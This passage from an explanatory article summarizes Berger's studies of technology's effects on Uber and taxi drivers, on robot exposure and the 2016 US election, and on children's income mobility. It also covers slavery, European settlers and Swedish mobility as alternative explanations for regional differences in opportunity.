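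In *Creative destruction and the changing geography of European jobs* (2016), which he wrote alone, Berger argued that governments should invest in people's skills before trying to revive declining manufacturing towns, because subsidies for one town may only draw business away from another place. He had seen signs of the same danger in his study of Swedish railway towns. He also wanted more housing in growing cities and easier migration within Europe. Berger noted that each new high-tech job may create as many as four others nearby, which is another reason not to treat the 0.5 percent as the full effect of new technology on employment.

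His advice to teach abstract reasoning and complex problem-solving made sense while computers mainly helped the people who did such work. AI now does a good deal of that work, and the early evidence on what this means for cities is mixed. A 2025 Brookings Institution study, *Mapping the AI economy*, ranked San Francisco and San Jose well ahead of other American metropolitan areas in AI talent and innovation, as Berger and Frey's results would suggest. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also from 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Those occupations include software development, which is concentrated in the same cities. San Francisco may therefore be gaining new AI jobs while losing some of the entry-level jobs that used to lead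 to them, although neither study measured new work by counting job titles.

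## Who gains and who loses from technological change in his studies?

A city can gain from a new technology while many of its residents lose, and comparing cities reveals little about who those residents are. From 2017 onwards, Berger and his co-authors studied narrower groups: taxi drivers competing with Uber, voters in places where factories were buying robots, and children who grew up in such places.

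### Taxi drivers after Uber arrived

Uber opened in San Francisco in May 2010 and reached nearly every large American city within a few years. In *Drivers of Disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2017) used the different launch dates to estimate Uber's effect on drivers' work and pay. Across the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015, they compared changes in cities that had Uber with changes in cities still without it. Berger and Enflo had used the same method for railway towns. The data on drivers came from an annual census survey of one American in a hundred.

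They found no sign that taxi work had collapsed. Drivers' total hours rose by about 8 percent relative to cities without Uber, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 6 percent to a rise of 24 percent. For self-employed drivers the estimated rise was almost 50 percent, but that estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall.

But hourly earnings fell by up to 10 percent for drivers employed by taxi firms and other companies. Self-employed drivers seem to have earned up to 10 percent more, though this could be due to chance. When each city is allowed its own long-run trend, the estimated loss for employees shrinks to about 8 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero.

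In the working paper, Berger and colleagues found little evidence of harm overall, since the gains of the self-employed partly offset the losses of employees. They also questioned European efforts to ban or restrict Uber. The published article, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), instead emphasizes that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to those in other cities. It supports this by comparing taxi drivers with bus, tractor and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect.

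The later emphasis is fairer to the taxi drivers. The census survey counts many Uber drivers as self-employed taxi drivers, so much of the gain may have gone to newcomers, which doesn't help a taxi firm's employee whose pay has dropped. Passengers also gained. The working paper cites an estimate that Uber's cheaper service was worth $6.8 billion more to them in 2015 than they paid for it.

All three researchers worked at universities. According to the working paper, the bank Citi funded Chen and Frey, and the information on Uber's spread came from Uber.

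### Uber's own drivers in London

Berger's other Uber study had much closer ties to the company. Two of the four co-authors of *Uber Happy?* (2018), Guy Levin and Santosh Rao Danda, were Uber employees. Uber also supplied drivers' pay records and commissioned the survey, which the polling company ORB carried out. The paper discloses these ties on its first page. Berger and Frey state that they had no material financial relationship with Uber, and that Uber could check how they presented its confidential information but could not influence the analysis or dispute the findings. The article appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2019.

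ORB interviewed 1,001 active Uber drivers in London in March 2018. Most were male immigrants, and three-quarters had a lower weekly income than the median London worker. Yet only 2 percent had been unemployed before they joined, and 80 percent had left a permanent job. About 45 percent said their income had risen since joining, while 19 percent said it had fallen.

The median driver received £16.50 for each hour logged into the app, after Uber's fee. Berger and colleagues subtracted the cost of the car, fuel, insurance and licences, which left about £11. The legal minimum for employees over 25 was £7.50 at the time, and the voluntary London Living Wage was £10.20. But employees in Britain get at least 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year, and Uber's drivers got none. Adjusted for the lack of holiday pay, £11 an hour is worth about £9.80.

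The costs are the least certain part of the calculation. Drivers reported their main weekly expenses, which the researchers divided by the hours drivers said they drove. The median driver reported 40 hours a week with Uber and 50 hours of driving in all, but the app recorded only about 30 hours with Uber. If the true total was 40 rather than 50, hourly costs would be about a quarter higher, and earnings would drop to around £10 an hour. A separate estimate, based on the income full-time drivers reported, came to £11.51 an hour. Overstated hours would make that figure too low, so £11 may still be roughly right.

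Uber drivers in London reported higher life satisfaction than other workers in the city, but also more anxiety. Berger and colleagues suggest that both may come from having more control over one's work, because self-employed people often show the same pattern. Drivers who joined for the flexible hours were more satisfied than the rest, while the minority who wanted to be employees were less satisfied and more anxious.

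The more positive half of this result calls for caution, because the survey reached only people who were still driving and missed anyone who had tried Uber, disliked it and quit. And although 81 percent preferred to stay independent contractors, the only alternative in the question was a minimum wage and holiday pay with less freedom over their hours, so drivers who wanted both the benefits and the freedom could not say so. In the Oxford Martin School's 2018 announcement of the study, Berger called the reasons people move into gig work "another important area for future research".

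### Robots and the 2016 election

People who lose from a technology may also respond through their votes. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election.

Berger and his coauthors started from the British Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46 percent and real wages by only 14 percent, while handloom weavers' incomes collapsed. The workers who attacked the machines could not vote, unlike the American workers who later lost out to robots. The government sent 12,000 troops against these Luddites.

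Nobody had counted the robots in each American county, so the researchers estimated exposure from the local mix of industries. The International Federation of Robotics publishes the number of robots in each industry nationally. For each of 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market, they calculated:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

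The rise in robots covers 2011 to 2015. In a hypothetical area, 5 percent of people make cars and 10 percent make metal goods. If car makers across the country added 20 robots per 1,000 workers, metal firms added 2, and other industries didn't change, the area's exposure would be 0.05 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.2. The actual average exposure was 0.82.

Frey and colleagues compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Without controls, each extra unit of exposure was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points for Trump. With controls for education, race, manufacturing, routine jobs, Chinese imports and other factors, the figure was 1.2. When they compared only counties within the same state, it fell to 0.5.

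The result could have other causes, because places with many robots are mostly old manufacturing areas, where people had many other reasons to be unhappy in 2016. The researchers addressed this with controls and with an instrumental variable, which recalculated exposure using each area's industries in 1980, long before the events of the 2010s. Using the instrument raised the within-state estimate to 1.3. But areas that specialized in cars in 1980 had more in common than robots, including decades of plant closures and weakening unions, and the instrument cannot separate the effects of these. A second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, was too weak to help once all the controls were included.

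Trump also barely mentioned technology in his campaign, but Frey and colleagues reply that voters can want change without knowing the cause of their troubles. They cite a 2014 survey of Americans without work, in which 35 percent gave technology as a reason, slightly more than the 32 percent who blamed jobs going overseas.

### Would fewer robots have elected Clinton?

The paper's best-known claim comes from a simple calculation. The researchers used their estimate of 1.3 points per unit of exposure to work out how many votes Trump would have lost to Hillary Clinton in each county if exposure had been lower, then added up the results by state. A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win.

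| Robot exposure, 2011–2015 | States that switch to Clinton | Trump's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | none | 306 |
| 10 percent lower | Michigan | 290 |
| 75 percent lower | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280 |
| 95 percent lower | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260 |

So Clinton would win only if the growth in robots almost stopped, and then only because Pennsylvania would switch by 0.01 percent of the vote, or roughly 600 ballots. If the estimate of 1.3 were just 3 percent smaller, Trump would keep the state and the presidency, and the estimate's margin of error is more than 50 percent in either direction. With the within-state estimate of 0.5, made without the instrument, only Michigan would switch.

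The calculation also holds everything else fixed. Without robots, some factories might have lost business to foreign competitors and the same counties might have lost the same jobs, or the candidates might have campaigned differently. Because the method compares counties with one another, it cannot measure any effect robots had on voters everywhere.

Frey and colleagues ask readers to interpret the exercise carefully, though they say flatly in their abstract that the three states would have swung. The county results are decent evidence that places with more exposure to robots moved further towards Trump. They cannot show that the people who lost jobs to robots were the ones who changed their votes, since a county's vote also includes their neighbours, employers and retired parents. Citi funded Chen and Frey's work on this paper too.

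### Children in places with more robots

Berger had raised the question of children's prospects in his British Academy project, and his most direct evidence on it is a 2022 study with the sociologist Per Engzell. *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States* compared the spread of industrial robots across 722 local labour markets with children's chances there of rising above their parents' income.

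Upward mobility was significantly lower in areas more exposed to robots. The effect was clearest for boys from low-income homes, and Berger and Engzell trace it to where the children grew up. A shortage of factory jobs when the boys reached working age is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. A father's lost wages or a town's shrinking tax base could have hurt them years earlier.

Like the election study, this one compares places, so it cannot show whether the children who fell behind were those whose own parents had lost work. A more recent study by other researchers, summarized in RFBerlin's *When Robots Enter the Workplace*, compares children by their parents' occupations and industries. Children of exposed parents earned less as adults, and the losses fell mainly on low-income families, where parents' pay and job security had suffered. Richer families largely shielded their children.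 These findings support Berger and Engzell's result and suggest that the harm comes through the family's finances.

### Slavery and settlers as rival explanations

Berger has also traced differences in mobility within the United States to slavery. *Places of Persistence* (Berger, 2018) compares 499 commuting zones by the share of their population that was enslaved in 1860. It uses mobility estimates that the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues made from the tax records of more than 10 million children born in the early 1980s.

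In areas with no enslaved people in 1860, a child born into the poorest fifth of families had more than a 10 percent chance of reaching the richest fifth. In areas where slavery had been most widespread, the chance was about 4 percent. Where the enslaved share of the population had been 30 percentage points higher, children from poor families had adult incomes about 4 percentiles lower. Comparing areas within the same state and controlling for past and present economic conditions reduced that gap to about 1.7 percentiles.

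Poorer families might simply have stayed in or moved to these areas. To test this, Berger used Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren's estimates, based on families who moved, of how much each year of childhood in a place changes a child's later income. Each year in an area where the share enslaved had been 30 points higher lowered adult income by about 0.45 percent, or 9 percent over a 20-year childhood. This estimate also comes from the simple comparison, and the controls cut it by about half.

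Berger used how well cotton grows in each area as an instrument for slavery. Good cotton land was associated with low mobility only in areas that had had slavery. This check is persuasive because it makes it hard to attribute the low mobility to the soil itself.

It is less clear why the effect lasted. Differences in segregation, inequality and school quality explained little of it. When Berger controlled for the share of families headed by single mothers, the link with slavery almost disappeared. He takes this to suggest that slavery's effect on family structure matters most, but warns that there are probably several causes. Poor prospects for men can also lead to fewer marriages, so single parenthood may be partly a result of low mobility.

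Berger and Engzell found in *American geography of opportunity reveals European origins* (2019) that income equality and mobility in American areas resemble those in the countries their European settlers came from. Both are highest where the descendants of Scandinavians and Germans predominate, lower in places with French or Italian heritage, and lowest in those with British roots. Black residents' mobility varies in a similar way, so habits passed down within immigrant families cannot fully explain the pattern. In a column for VoxEU, they suggest that settlers' ideas about how to organize society shaped local policies and opportunities for generations.

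This evidence is weaker than the evidence on slavery because Scandinavians settled largely in the Upper Midwest, which had family farms and no plantations. That makes it hard to separate the settlers' influence from that of the conditions already there.

These histories and automation mostly explain different parts of the pattern. Slavery ended in 1865 and cannot by itself explain why a place became less mobile after 1990, but the Deep South was already behind before robots arrived, so they cannot explain its earlier lag. *The changing geography of social mobility in the United States* (2020) supports this division by showing that mobility fell sharply in the Midwest as economic activity moved away, while it stayed low in the South even as activity moved in.

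Slavery and robots are competing explanations for today's regional differences. An area's past affects which industries it attracts, and so how many robots it gets. Berger's main estimates for slavery do not control for robots, so it would be wrong to add the two effects together as separate shares of the same gap. Automation is the more useful explanation for a town that has lost its car plant, but the older history probably matters more for the broad difference between Mississippi and Minnesota.

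### Sweden, and what the fellowship project asks

In *Social Mobility in Sweden Before the Welfare State* (2023), Berger, Engzell and colleagues used old censuses to compare the occupations of parents and children. They found that Sweden already had high social mobility several decades before the welfare state, which people often credit for the country's high mobility today. Mobility was higher than in other European countries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and closer to that of the very mobile nineteenth-century United States.

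This fits the idea that Scandinavian emigrants took something with them, since Sweden had high social mobility before it had generous public services. A simpler explanation is that people may have moved up because industry was creating jobs and they could travel to them. Within Sweden, mobility was higher in municipalities with more economic growth and more migration. The study reports correlations, so it can't show which came first.

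Even in this era of high mobility, the Swedish inventors whom Berger and Prawitz studied came largely from a small elite. A farmhand's son could become a factory worker or a clerk far more easily than he could become an inventor.

Swedish industrialization and American robots seem to have had opposite effects on poor children. This may be because Swedish factories and railways created many jobs that a farm labourer could do, whereas robots removed jobs of that kind. However, one study measures mobility by occupation and the other by income, and neither tests this explanation.

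Berger's Pro Futura project on technological upheaval and mobility directly addresses who gains and who loses from technological change. None of his 2025 and 2026 publications on the LUSEM list is about mobility.
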